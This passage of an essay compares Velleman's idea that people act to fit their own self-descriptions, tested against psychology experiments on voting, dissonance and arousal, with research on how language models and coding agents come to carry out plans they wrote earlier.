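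The largest trial covered 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania in 2008. Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, compared people who got no call with people who got one of three kinds. A call reminding people to vote had no effect. When callers also asked whether people intended to vote, turnout rose by an estimated 2 percentage points among those reached, which could easily be due to chance. When callers then asked what time people would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing just beforehand, turnout rose by 4.1 points.

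The two estimates are too close, and too uncertain, to show that making a detailed plan added anything to the prediction before it. The third call's effect came entirely from households with one eligible voter, where it was 9.1 points. Nickerson and Rogers suggest that people who live with other voters have usually talked about voting and already have a plan. People in one-voter households did answer "don't know" to the planning questions more often, which supports this explanation. It is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results. The abstract of *Implementation Intentions, Information, and Voter Turnout* describes the finding as largely unreplicated.

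Other researchers changed the wording so that people would describe what they were as well as what they would do. They asked how important it was either "to be a voter" or "to vote" in the coming election. According to Pacific Standard's *Just How Easy Is It to Get People to Vote?*, the first wording originally raised turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points more than the second. Alan Gerber, who had also worked on the failed prediction trial, then led a test with 11,099 people in three states and found no difference between the wordings. FORRT's *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the original result, and both failed.

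Wood, Conner and Miles (2016), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 published tests, which weren't limited to voting, and found a small average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of people would do something anyway, an effect of that size means roughly 60% would do it after being asked. The true effect may be smaller, because experiments that find nothing are less likely to get published. So asking people what they will do probably changes what some of them do, but the 25-point effect at Ohio State seems to have been inflated by chance.

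### Acting out a feeling

Velleman's robot broke down the closet door partly because it had said that it was getting frightened. To argue that people behave similarly, he relies on experiments in which people misread their own bodies.

In 1962 Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer told volunteers that they were testing how a vitamin affected eyesight. Two thirds of the volunteers got adrenaline instead, and the rest got salt water. Some of those on adrenaline were told to expect trembling hands and a racing heart, and others were not. Each volunteer then spent time with an actor who became either angry or giddy. The unwarned volunteers on adrenaline joined in more than the others. Schachter and Singer concluded that these volunteers had interpreted their racing hearts as anger or high spirits and acted accordingly.

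This experiment hasn't held up well. Velleman himself notes that critics repeatedly questioned its methods. When Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo tried a version of it in 1979, a giddy actor didn't make volunteers more cheerful when they hadn't been warned about the effects of the adrenaline. In the same year Christina Maslach, who used hypnosis instead of adrenaline, found that unexplained arousal tended to feel unpleasant whatever mood the actor displayed.

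The psychologist Daryl Bem pointed out that, in the original results, the actor had affected the volunteers' behavior more than their reports of what they felt. If a self-description had been guiding the behavior, we might expect the opposite. Velleman replies that the volunteers may have pictured an emotion without naming it. That is possible, but then we have very little evidence that there was a self-description.

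He puts more weight on work by Dolf Zillmann and colleagues. In a 1974 experiment, someone provoked the participants, who then exercised hard. Those who got a chance to retaliate after a delay retaliated more than those who got it right away. Zillmann's explanation was that people first attribute their racing hearts to the exercise, but later mistake their remaining arousal for anger. A follow-up experiment tested this timing and found a middle period in which people were still physically aroused but thought the effects of the exercise had worn off. They rated erotic material as more arousing than usual only during that period.

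Leonard Berkowitz and Charles Turner manipulated people's beliefs about themselves more directly, by changing how angry they thought they were at a particular person. This changed how severely participants punished that person, but not how they treated a third party. Susan Brodt and Philip Zimbardo led shy women to blame their pounding hearts on a loud noise rather than on their shyness, and the women then acted less shyly with a stranger.

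These results are hard to explain as vanity, since few people are flattered to learn that they are angry. But the belief may have changed the feeling itself. In Schachter's theory, arousal that you take for anger *is* anger. The participants would then have retaliated because they were angry, not because retaliating fitted their idea of themselves. Similarly, a shy woman who blames the noise may stop worrying about her nerves and so become less nervous. In Velleman's account, the description also motivates the action directly, apart from any effect on the feeling, and none of these experiments measures that motive separately.

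### "You are tidy"

Velleman's best examples of people living up to a description of their character involve children. In a 1975 experiment by Richard Miller and colleagues, some schoolchildren were told repeatedly that they ought to be tidy, while others were told that they *were* tidy. Both groups littered less at first. The children told they ought to be tidy soon went back to littering as much as a comparison group, but those told they were tidy stayed tidier.

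Joan Grusec and Erica Redler tested in 1980 whether a compliment alone could explain the second group's behavior. They got children to give some of the marbles they had won to poor children, then praised some for giving and told others that it showed they liked to help people. Among eight-year-olds, both remarks led the children to give more marbles, but only being told they liked to help made them more generous later, when they could leave colored pencils for their classmates. Neither remark affected five- and six-year-olds, who may have been too young to understand that a trait carries over from one situation to another.

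Still, "helpful" and "tidy" are flattering descriptions, and the children may have wanted to keep deserving them. To rule this out, we would need people who act to fit an unflattering description, like the student in Lecky's book who can't spell.

In 1962, Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith tested whether people who expect to do badly will undo their own success. They asked participants to pick out the schizophrenics from a set of photographs, which were in fact chosen at random from a Harvard yearbook so that the experimenters could invent the scores. Some participants were told that they had failed repeatedly and then suddenly done well. Given a chance to redo the last set, they changed more of their answers than people who were told they had done badly throughout, as if they were uncomfortable with success. Only some later attempts to replicate this result succeeded. Velleman mentions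 one possible reason, that a few minutes of bad scores can't give someone a firm belief about themselves. The most convincing replication used people who already had a settled low opinion of themselves, but he still considers the question open.

William Swann has better evidence that people protect a low opinion of themselves. People with such an opinion tend to choose partners who share it, and to believe and remember criticism that agrees with it. But Swann's work doesn't show that they do a task badly, such as misspelling words, in order to keep believing they are bad at it.

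### Explaining a lie

In the best-known experiments in Velleman's survey, people say something untrue. Researchers have since adapted this design for language models. In 1959 Festinger and Carlsmith gave people a very dull task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was fun. The people who got $1 came to believe the task had been fun, while those who got $20 still thought it was dull. Festinger and Carlsmith proposed that the $1 group felt a stronger clash, or dissonance, between what they thought and what they had done, and changed their opinion to reduce it.

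Velleman favors Aronson's version of the theory, in which dissonance arises when people act in ways they wouldn't have expected of themselves. Twenty dollars seems enough to explain the lie, but a subject who lied for one dollar needs another explanation and concludes that they enjoyed the task. Bem thought the result didn't require any discomfort, because people infer their attitudes from their behavior as an onlooker would. Velleman answers that people wouldn't make these inferences unless they wanted to understand themselves, so Bem's explanation relies on the same motive.

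The participants changed their minds after they had told the lie, so they were revising the story, not doing what they had said. Velleman uses dissonance as evidence for the motive itself, and that evidence is now weaker than he thought. He wrote that researchers had replicated the effect hundreds if not thousands of times. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a test of a related design, run by 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after being told they could refuse, and others wrote one with little choice. People who had written against their own opinion ended up closer to the essay's position than people who had written about something neutral, but the freedom to refuse made no significant difference.

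That is the comparison that matters for Velleman. If I write an essay because someone told me to, I already know why I wrote it and have nothing left to explain, so my opinion should move less than that of someone who could have refused. Apparently it doesn't move less, so a simpler explanation may be enough, such as people partly persuading themselves when they think up arguments.

### Other reasons to keep to what one said

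Even if predicting their own behavior changes what some people do, they may act as they predicted for reasons unrelated to making sense of themselves.

Asking people about an act might change their behavior just by bringing the act to mind. Greenwald and colleagues suggested in 1988 that after a call about voting, thoughts in favor of voting come more easily, so people decide less automatically the next day. *Questioning behavioural intentions increases both healthy and unhealthy snacking in three studies* supports something like this. People asked about healthy snacks ate more healthy snacks, and people asked about unhealthy snacks ate more unhealthy ones. This happened whether the question was about eating the snacks or not eating them, which suggests that the topic mattered more than the answer. But this explanation can't easily account for why Sherman's questions made people less likely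 to do something undesirable, or why a plain reminder had no effect in Pennsylvania.

People also want to look consistent to others. The Ohio State callers took students' full names and said they might call back, so a student who had said yes had some reason to follow through and avoid an awkward conversation. The snacking results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, since eating more junk food doesn't make anyone look better. An experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell, which Greenwald and colleagues describe, suggests the same, because its participants seem to have had little reason to be embarrassed by their choices. They predicted how they would choose among three sequences of tones over 60 trials. Compared with the choices of people who had made no predictions, their later choices shifted in the direction they had predicted.

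A student might also have treated "yes, I'll vote" as a promise. A promise gives someone else a claim on us, and usually only that person can release us from it, whereas I can drop an intention to go for a walk by changing my mind. Velleman's examples can obscure this difference because he discusses promises together with remarks like "I'm going home", which may have no audience. The students in the voting experiments were talking to a stranger by phone, so we can't tell whether they thought they were making a promise or only stating an intention. The people choosing tones presumably didn't feel that they owed anyone a particular choice.

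Michael Bratman's planning theory is the most serious alternative to Velleman's. In his account, we have too little time and attention to keep reconsidering everything, so we settle some questions in advance and arrange other things around the answers. If I've decided to vote before work, I set an earlier alarm and tell a colleague I may be late. Reopening the decision would take effort and might upset those arrangements, so it makes sense to leave it alone unless something important changes. On this view, the callers at Ohio State got some students to settle a question they had left open, and by the next day the students had no reason to reopen it, whether or not they wanted to understand themselves.

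Bratman's theory can therefore explain the voting and volunteering results at least as well as Velleman's can. It is less able to explain experiments in which people retaliate because they think they are angry, since those people haven't planned anything. These experiments could favor Velleman's theory, but they may only show that beliefs about a feeling can change the feeling.

### A story for a later self

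Bratman's theory has its own gap, because it doesn't explain why it is rational to stick to a plan when you are tempted to abandon it. Suppose you decide in the afternoon to skip dessert, but by evening you want it so much that you would change your mind if you reconsidered. Sticking to the plan saves you the effort of reconsidering, but that isn't enough to make it rational, since reconsidering would take only a second.

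Hinchman's *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* explains Bratman's answer, which is that you can sensibly stick to an intention if you expect that you would later regret dropping it and wouldn't regret keeping it. This also gives Bratman a solution to Kavka's toxin puzzle. You can intend to skip dessert because you would regret eating it, but you can't intend to drink the toxin because, with a million dollars in the bank, you wouldn't regret pouring it away. Velleman, by contrast, thought that a player who expects more rounds has a reason to drink.

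Hinchman accepts much of this but asks why regret you will feel next week should matter to you now. He thinks forming an intention is like telling a story to a self who will exist after the story is over. The self at the dinner table is a character in it, who may find the plan absurd when dessert arrives but can also look ahead to the end, when refusing will make sense. Hinchman also weakens Bratman's condition about regret. Any action can turn out badly for unforeseen reasons, so you only have to expect that you won't later think you were irrational.

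Hinchman agrees with Bratman that how a plan will look from its end helps to keep it stable, and with Velleman that we need to understand what we are doing each time we commit ourselves. But he doesn't think that a wish to fit a description is enough. A toddler piling up pillows might announce that he is building a fort to keep safe from the animals. If all he wants is to match the description "fort-builder" at each moment, his story about the dangerous animals plays no part in explaining what he does.

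Hinchman's proposal is an argument about rationality, but it could be tested in an experiment. If he is right, people should resist temptation better after describing how the whole episode will look once it is over than after just saying what they will do. The Pennsylvania callers asked people about what they would be doing *before* they voted, so their results don't test this prediction.

### People who don't live their lives as stories

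The philosopher Galen Strawson says that he doesn't experience his life as a story. In his 2004 paper "Against Narrativity", he contrasts people who feel that the self they are now was there in the past and will be there in the future with people who have little or no such feeling. He places himself in the second group. He remembers things that happened to him, but without much sense that the self now remembering them was present. He denies that everyone lives like the first group, or that everyone should.

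The stories Velleman needs may be no longer than a meal or a telephone call. Someone like Strawson, who has no sense of a life story, would refute him if he thought agents had to turn their whole lives into one story, but such a person can still say "I'm going home" and leave because they said it. Strawson foresaw this kind of reply. He remarked that if making a cup of coffee counts as a narrative because it requires thinking ahead and doing things in the right order, then the claim that we live in narratives is trivial.

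I think Velleman can accept half of that. The other half, that his theory is therefore empty, doesn't follow, because it isn't trivial that saying "I'm going to make coffee" should help to get the coffee made. It is doubtful, though, whether "story" is the right word for such a short description, which adds to Ward's doubts about how much narrative contributes to the theory. Strawson's testimony also can't settle whether he has the intelligibility motive, since Velleman thinks it usually operates without our noticing.

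People may differ in how much they want to be consistent. Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues persuaded children to give away part of their winnings, then gave them further chances to share. Among children old enough to understand that traits last, those who scored higher on a separate measure of wanting to be consistent were more likely to keep sharing. In the worked example's terms, *w* may be large for one child and close to zero for another.

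### What this leaves of the human case

I'm quite confident that asking people about a future act sometimes changes what they do, but much less confident that their *answers* change it. The best evidence that answers matter is that behavior sometimes shifts toward whatever people predicted, as it did with Sherman's undesirable act and with the tones. Both experiments are decades old. To test properly whether answers change behavior, researchers would have to lead similar people to give different answers to the same question, and the voting trials didn't do this.

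The motive is even less certain. Wood and colleagues found little support for dissonance as an explanation of why asking people questions changes their behavior, or for three other explanations they examined, including the idea that questions make attitudes come to mind more easily. So nobody has a well-supported account of the mechanism. Velleman concluded that people appear to act in line with the motives and traits they ascribe to themselves, but he claimed only that the research is consistent with their doing so in order to understand themselves.

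A model that only sometimes lives up to its self-descriptions is like people in that respect. But even if a model followed its stated plans as reliably as people do, that wouldn't show that it does so for Velleman's reason, because people may not follow theirs for that reason either. Velleman thought his arguments would still be philosophically interesting if people didn't have the motive at all, because they would still describe a possible kind of agent. A machine could be an agent of that kind even if we aren't.

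## How does a language model come to do what it wrote earlier?

Psychologists can't look inside a voter to see what changed when the voter said they would vote. With a language model, engineers can trace how an earlier sentence reaches a later action, because they designed the path it takes. They know much less about what the trained network does with that sentence.

Take a coding agent that has just written "I will run the tests first." The command that runs them is also text, so the model produces the plan and the act in the same way, by drawing one token at a time. If the task is *T*, the plan *S* and the command *A*, then

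P(*S* and *A*, given *T*) = P(*S*, given *T*) × P(*A*, given *T* and *S*).

The plan affects the probability of the command through the last factor. If the earlier draws had produced a different plan, the network would have computed that probability from different text. This doesn't require the network to store an intention or to check its behavior against a promise.

### How a later step gets at an earlier sentence

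Most current language models are transformers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a transformer has some layers that process information at each token's position and others, called attention layers, that move information between positions. A plan the model wrote earlier can therefore affect a new token only through attention.

An attention layer contains many heads, each of which looks up information separately. At the current position, a head computes a query, a list of numbers that roughly encodes what information would be useful there. Every earlier position has a key, which encodes what kind of information it holds, and a value, which encodes the information itself. The head compares its query with each key to get a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A position with score *s* gets a weight of e^*s*,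 divided by the sum of the same quantity for all positions. The head then uses these weights to compute a weighted average of the values.

Suppose the agent has finished testing, and a head's query matches the next item on the agent's list. The word "correct" in the plan scores 4, and two other words score 1 each. "Correct" then gets about 91% of the weight. If a hundred other words score 1, its share falls to about 17%, even though its own score hasn't changed. A second copy of the plan would bring the two copies' combined share to about 29%. Real heads can learn larger gaps between scores than in this invented example, but it shows how a long log can reduce the attention a plan gets and why repeating the plan may help.

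Some attention heads copy earlier text. An induction head finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and raises the probability of whatever came next there. If the plan mentions a file called "parse_date.py" and the agent has now written "parse", the head makes the rest of the name more likely. Copying helps carry a file name from the plan into a command, but it doesn't explain why the agent runs the tests instead of writing the plan again.

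### The trip to the library

The network can follow a plan with the matching act only if it has learned how announcements relate to acts. Suppose its training text contains many stories about a kind of character who goes to the library 30% of the time. The character announces the trip in 60% of the cases where it goes and in 3% of the cases where it doesn't.

| | Announces a trip | Says nothing | Total |
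|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Doesn't go | 0.021 | 0.679 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.201 | 0.799 | 1 |

Once the character has said "I'm going to the library", the probability that it goes is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.021), or about 90%. Without an announcement, it is 0.12 / 0.799, or about 15%. The probabilities differ because the announcement is evidence of what the character will do. Marks and colleagues similarly describe prompting as conditioning a predictive model, in the probability-theory sense, and an announcement adds to the text the model is conditioned on.

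When a model that has learned these proportions writes the story itself, it produces the announcement in about 20% of runs, and in those runs the character then goes 90% of the time. Over many runs the character still goes 30% of the time, so the model's stories reproduce the table. But the announcement plays a different role. The original characters may have decided to go before they mentioned it, in which case the remark had no effect on the trip. In the model's stories, the announcement raises the probability of going to 90% because it is evidence about the speaker. The model then draws the next event from that probability, which makes the announcement a cause of the act as well.

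In the original stories, the announcement and the action share a common cause, but in the model the announcement directly influences the action. We could see the difference by inserting the announcement ourselves. If an editor added it to every original story before the character acted, and it really had no effect, the characters would still go 30% of the time. If an experimenter added it to the model's context every time, the characters would go 90% of the time.

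The strength of that influence depends on who is speaking and how likely the act was beforehand. If the character were a braggart who announced a trip in 40% of the cases where it then stayed home, the announcement would raise the probability of a trip only to about 39%. For a character who goes 1% of the time, with the original rates of announcing, the probability rises to about 17%, so the announcement usually turns out false, as it did for Velleman's robot with a nearly flat battery.

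### Taking one's own words as evidence

A model can go wrong when it treats a remark it drew at random as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from recordings of the expert. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, so it picks each box half the time. In the recordings, the box the expert opened always held the prize, so after picking box 1 the model is certain that it will find the prize there, although the probability is still one half.

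Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They also imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu and then takes its own remark as evidence that they are. They propose treating the model's outputs as interventions, which are not evidence about whatever would normally have caused them. For example, if someone picks box 1 without knowing where the prize is, their choice is not evidence that the prize is there.

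In the library example, the hidden cause is the character's intention. A model corrected with this remedy would no longer treat the announcement of a trip as a sign that the character intends to go, so it could announce the trip and then send the character to the library only 30% of the time. The uncorrected model follows through because of the "delusion". If the people in the original stories sometimes went partly *because* they had said they would, as Velleman thinks people do, some of the link between announcing a trip and going would survive the correction.

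The remedy depends on the prize being in its box before anyone chooses, so that the choice can't move it. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the choice came first and determined where the prize was, the model's certainty would be justified. The fast-food menu is like the original boxes, since it stays the same whatever the assistant says. A future trip is more like the reversed case. The uncorrected model may be wrong to infer that it intended the trip all along, but its prediction that the trip is now likely is correct.

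### Drawing the same sentence again

The voting experiments couldn't get similar people to give different answers to the same question. Researchers can easily do the equivalent with a language model by stopping a run just before a sentence, resampling that sentence many times, and letting each version continue. The earlier text and everything the network has computed from it are identical in every version. If the continuations differ systematically depending on the resampled sentence, an earlier inclination can't explain the difference.

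In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence in a model's written reasoning affected its final answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter model trained to reason in writing, and chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. For every sentence, they compared the final answers in 100 continuations that kept it with the answers in continuations that replaced it with a sentence of different meaning. Sentences that stated a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, affected the answers more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation.

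A cruder test had given the opposite result. When Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, the calculations seemed to matter most. Their explanation is that a calculation may be necessary for the answer even though an earlier sentence has already settled that the model will do it. For example, after writing "I'll convert both numbers to binary", the model will usually do the conversion.

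They also found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and plans were among the sentences that received the most attention. Disabling these heads hurt accuracy more than disabling random heads. So there is good evidence that stated plans can steer a reasoning model, at least on these problems. But the experiment mainly measured the final answer. A stated plan can change the answer even if the model doesn't carry it out, so we can't tell from this experiment how often models do what they say.

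### What later training adds

In the first phase of training, a model never continues from its own words. It predicts each token from the text a person wrote up to that point, and training makes the person's next token more probable. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) cites an argument that this weakens the pressure to plan. A model that fails to predict "an" in preparation for "accountant" incurs a slightly higher loss on that one token, but the training text then supplies the "an" for the next prediction.

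During post-training, developers train the model to follow instructions. This habit may carry over to the items on its own to-do list, even if nobody trained it on such lists.

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a whole task and receives a reward that depends on the result. For example, it might write out its reasoning and a plan, then edit some code, and a program then runs the tests. If they pass, training makes the tokens in that attempt more probable, including the plan and the commands that followed it. During each attempt, the model continues from its own earlier text, so what it writes early on can affect the reward. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this kind of training may put more pressure on models to plan.

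The reward reinforces following a plan only when doing so helps the agent succeed. If agents succeed in 80% of attempts when they follow their plans and 50% when they ignore them, training will favor following them. If the figures were reversed, training would favor ignoring plans or not writing them.

Reinforcement learning may also weaken a model's tendency to continue as it began. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total. On each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number in a list and add it to the total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Even very large models, which were almost perfect with an error-free history, did worse when it contained errors.

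The continuation account predicts this, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. But Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to think before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have optimized the models for success rather than for the most likely continuation. They also suggest that the models may have benefited because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so each turn began without it. Deleting the history also helped models without this training, which gives the second explanation some support.

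If a reasoning model can ignore a hundred of its own wrong answers, simple continuation probably isn't the whole reason it follows its plan. Bogdan and colleagues' reasoning model also seemed to focus its attention on particular sentences more than the model it was built from did. Perhaps models learn in training to rely more on plans and less on old answers. This would fit both findings, but they come from different models and tasks, and nobody seems to have tested the two effects together.

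### What the software adds

The software around a model controls what stays in its context. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* credits a constantly rewritten to-do file with keeping an agent on course, but gives no measured comparison. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison for a closely related case, in which people wrote the plan and the agent only had to follow it. They examined 21,120 runs in which a coding agent, using one of four models, tried to fix real software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and check the patch.

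In one version of the experiment, the software put the plan back into the context every five steps. All four models then fixed more bugs. DeepSeek-V3 also followed the plan more closely, while the other three followed it about as closely as before. When the researchers took the plan away, DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell substantially, even though it had followed the plan less closely than the other models. So a plan can apparently help an agent that doesn't follow every step. Liu and colleagues think the reminders stop agents from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated directories.

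The runs also contain an example of a common cause. Without a plan, the model Devstral-small still mostly went through the four standard phases. When given a plan that put patching the code before reproducing the bug, it usually reproduced the bug first. If we had seen only its runs with the standard plan, we might have concluded that it was following the plan.

Software can also enforce a plan instead of only showing it to the model. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using a model's written plan. In the first, the plan was in the context while the model chose one action at a time, and the model often failed to carry out the steps in order. In the second, the model declared what kind of planning the task needed, and a program built for that kind controlled the run. One such program assigned subgoals to separate workers,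 and another revised the remaining plan after each step.

Enforcement raised success from 48% to 92% on a set of simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software bugs. On the household tasks, the best program tried several plans and kept the most promising run, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts. Enforcement also makes a match between plan and act harder to interpret. If a program doesn't start step 3 until step 2 is over, we learn very little about the model from the order of the steps, because the program sets that order.

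Even without enforcement, writing something down can keep it available to later steps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a count stays accurate when the model writes it out and reads it back at every step. In another experiment that the paper discusses, models that had to keep count without writing it down lost track of which round they were in. But inserting blocks of other material harmed the written count far more than it harmed the model's handling of each separate step.

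### Plans that never reach the page

A model may also have a plan that it doesn't write down. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call a plan explicit if it is part of the model's output and implicit if it exists only in the hidden activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output.

The best-known example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to choose its rhyme only when it got to the end of the line. Instead they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. (A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for some concept, such as a particular word.)

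To find out whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed them and activated a feature for "green". This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. When they injected a planned word into 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases, often with earlier words that led up to it naturally. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words in the middle, because "like a" no longer led to the planned word, so the hidden plan influenced the whole line. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model didn't always plan or because their tools missed some plans.

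Hidden plans reach later tokens through attention, just as written plans do. Attention can carry forward what the network computed at the line break, even though no plan is written there.

Researchers disagree about how common this is in other models. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it at a single token near the end of a poem's first line. This changed the rhyme at the end of the second line in models of every size, and they concluded that implicit planning is universal.

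Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard. To count as planning, a representation of the coming word must both cause the model to produce that word and shape the words before it. Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, met this standard on a small scale, writing "an" partly because of a feature for the upcoming word "accountant". But it rarely planned a whole line of verse. It usually wrote most of the second line before retrieving the sound it had to match from the first. Changing the stored sound changes the rhyme, even though the model hasn't chosen a word in advance.

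That could explain some of Maar and colleagues' results, but not all. They also took second lines out of their poems, removed the last word of each, and had the models complete them. The models produced the right rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must have been leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar check on lines a model wrote while they steered it toward a new rhyme. They found that those lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did.

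Model size may account for part of the disagreement. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that information about the rhyme is concentrated at the first line's last word and the line break, in a pattern that suggests such plans emerge in larger models. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for plans in models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. He replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the other rhyme, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. He thinks this limits Lindsey and colleagues' finding rather than refutes it, since they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is far larger.

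Another difference is that a stated plan can settle something the network had left open, while a hidden plan can only reflect what the text already made likely. The network's activity follows entirely from the text so far. The software then picks a token by a random draw, and only that token records the result. Before the character in the library story speaks, the network may already make a trip likely, but it can't contain the result of a draw that hasn't happened. Once "library" is in the text, every later step can use it.

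### What happens as a model's own text piles up

If a model's output keeps narrowing what it will do next, its internal state should become a better guide to its later output as it goes on. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) tested this with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They asked each model to repeatedly guess the heights of random adults in the UK. Each model produced 69 sequences of 60 guesses, with each sequence starting from a different height.

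The researchers recorded each model's internal state at the comma after each guess, then used regression to test how well those states predicted the third upcoming guess, a number eight tokens ahead. R² is the share of the variation between sequences that the regression accounts for, where 0 means none and 1 means all. As the models' own text accumulated, R² rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and toward 1.0 for Qwen.

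Yan and colleagues explain this as Bayesian inference. A prompt written by a person is slightly unlike the text a model produces, so many continuations seem reasonable at first, and the model relies heavily on its general expectations. As the model adds its own text, the context becomes more familiar, fewer continuations remain likely, and its plan becomes more stable. On this view, early plans look short-sighted because the model is still revising them.

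The rise fits that explanation, but there are simpler ones. Each internal state consists of more than 3,500 numbers, and each regression was fitted to only 69 sequences. With so many numbers to choose from, even a regression designed to use few of them can fit well by accident, and Yan and colleagues don't describe testing theirs on held-out sequences. Accidental fits alone wouldn't obviously produce a steady rise, but repetition might. The models always chose the most likely token, which often makes a model repeat itself, and repeated text is easy to predict. Hanna and Ameisen make the same point about a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, whose future output can be predicted from its internal state even though it doesn't need a plan.

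The height experiment also can't separate the effect of a model's own text from the effect of having more text of any kind. A second experiment by Yan and colleagues comes closer. They showed the models 64 numbers drawn at random around some average and asked them to continue. They then started again, showing each model only the 64 numbers it had just produced. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged about −2 after the random numbers and about 9 after its own. But when the true average was 30, Llama did slightly worse after its own numbers, and Qwen showed no significant difference at any of the seven averages tested. Yan and colleagues also caution that free text, where a model would normally state a plan, may not behave like lists of numbers.

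## What would make it the same mechanism?

When an office worker says "I'm going home" or a coding agent writes "I will run the tests first", the words can change what the speaker or writer does next. Whether they work the same way in both cases depends partly on what "the same" means. The fact that the agent is a machine doesn't settle the question, because Velleman's own illustration is a robot.

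### Three meanings of "the same"

The loosest standard is a shared outward pattern, in which a system says it will do something and then does it. This is too easy to meet, because even a robot that was already rolling toward the closet when it announced the trip would qualify, though its words had no effect.

A stricter standard is a shared functional role. A state's functional role consists of what causes it, which other states it interacts with, and what it causes. A spring in one clock and a battery in another can play the same role despite having little else in common. We can describe the role of the narrative push in Velleman's robot without mentioning its hardware. The push responds to what the robot says about itself and strengthens whichever act would make the statement true, but strong needs override it. A neural network could contain something with the same role even if no engineer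 put it there.

The strictest standard is a shared motive. Suppose two office workers each say they are going home, and ten minutes later both notice they are still at their desks. The first dislikes abandoning plans, and the second dislikes not understanding their own behavior. Then each realizes that they are staying because they dread an argument at home. The second worker feels better because staying now makes sense, but the first doesn't, because they still haven't followed the plan. Both felt an urge to leave after saying they would, and we can tell their motives apart only by finding out what would satisfy them.

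Functionalists think a state counts as a desire or a belief because of its functional role. They would say that the two workers also differ in functional role, if we describe the roles finely enough. That seems right, and it means researchers can look for such differences in what a system does. It won't satisfy someone who thinks a motive has to be felt. Velleman describes people's puzzlement about themselves as unpleasant, but he gives the robot only a disposition to keep its story and its life in agreement.

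### Five tests

The simplest test is to change the statement and see whether the act changes. Experimenters could stop an agent after it has read a bug report and write its next line for it, either "I'll run the tests first" or "I'll read the date code first". If the agent starts with the tests either way, its plans and acts probably match because of a common cause. If its first step follows the line they wrote, the statement influences the act. The experimenters should also try a line that mentions the tests without stating a plan, such as "This project has tests", since mentioning the tests may be enough to make the agent run them.

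Another test is to keep the sentence but attribute it to someone else. My neighbor's announcement that he is going home gives me no reason to go home. Likewise, an agent that wants to make sense of itself should be less inclined to act on "I'll run the tests first" if the line appears in notes left by a different agent that worked on the bug earlier. Moving the line into the user's message would be a poor test, because the model might read it as an order.

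Velleman's account requires the system to accept a statement as a description of itself, but the statement can come from someone else. If a user tells a model "You are careful", that could therefore have an effect, while the model's own statement "The last agent was careful" shouldn't. Schoolchildren, for example, apparently lived up to adults' remark that they were tidy.

Experimenters could also make the statement and the act clash. They might let an agent announce that it will run the tests, then insert a record of it editing the code instead. A system that wants to make sense of itself can go back and run the tests, or it can work out why it edited the code first. Velleman sees these as two phases of a single activity. The system should have less to repair if the log already explains the change, for example with a message that the test server was down. (The large replication of dissonance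 research didn't find the corresponding difference in people, so a model that failed this part would not be clearly unlike us.)

A system that wants its story to be true should also avoid announcing things it won't do. In the invented library story from the previous section, a character who seldom goes to the library still announces a trip now and then, and most of those announcements are false. A pure predictor that reproduced such stories faithfully would keep making false announcements, while a robot with this motive would stop.

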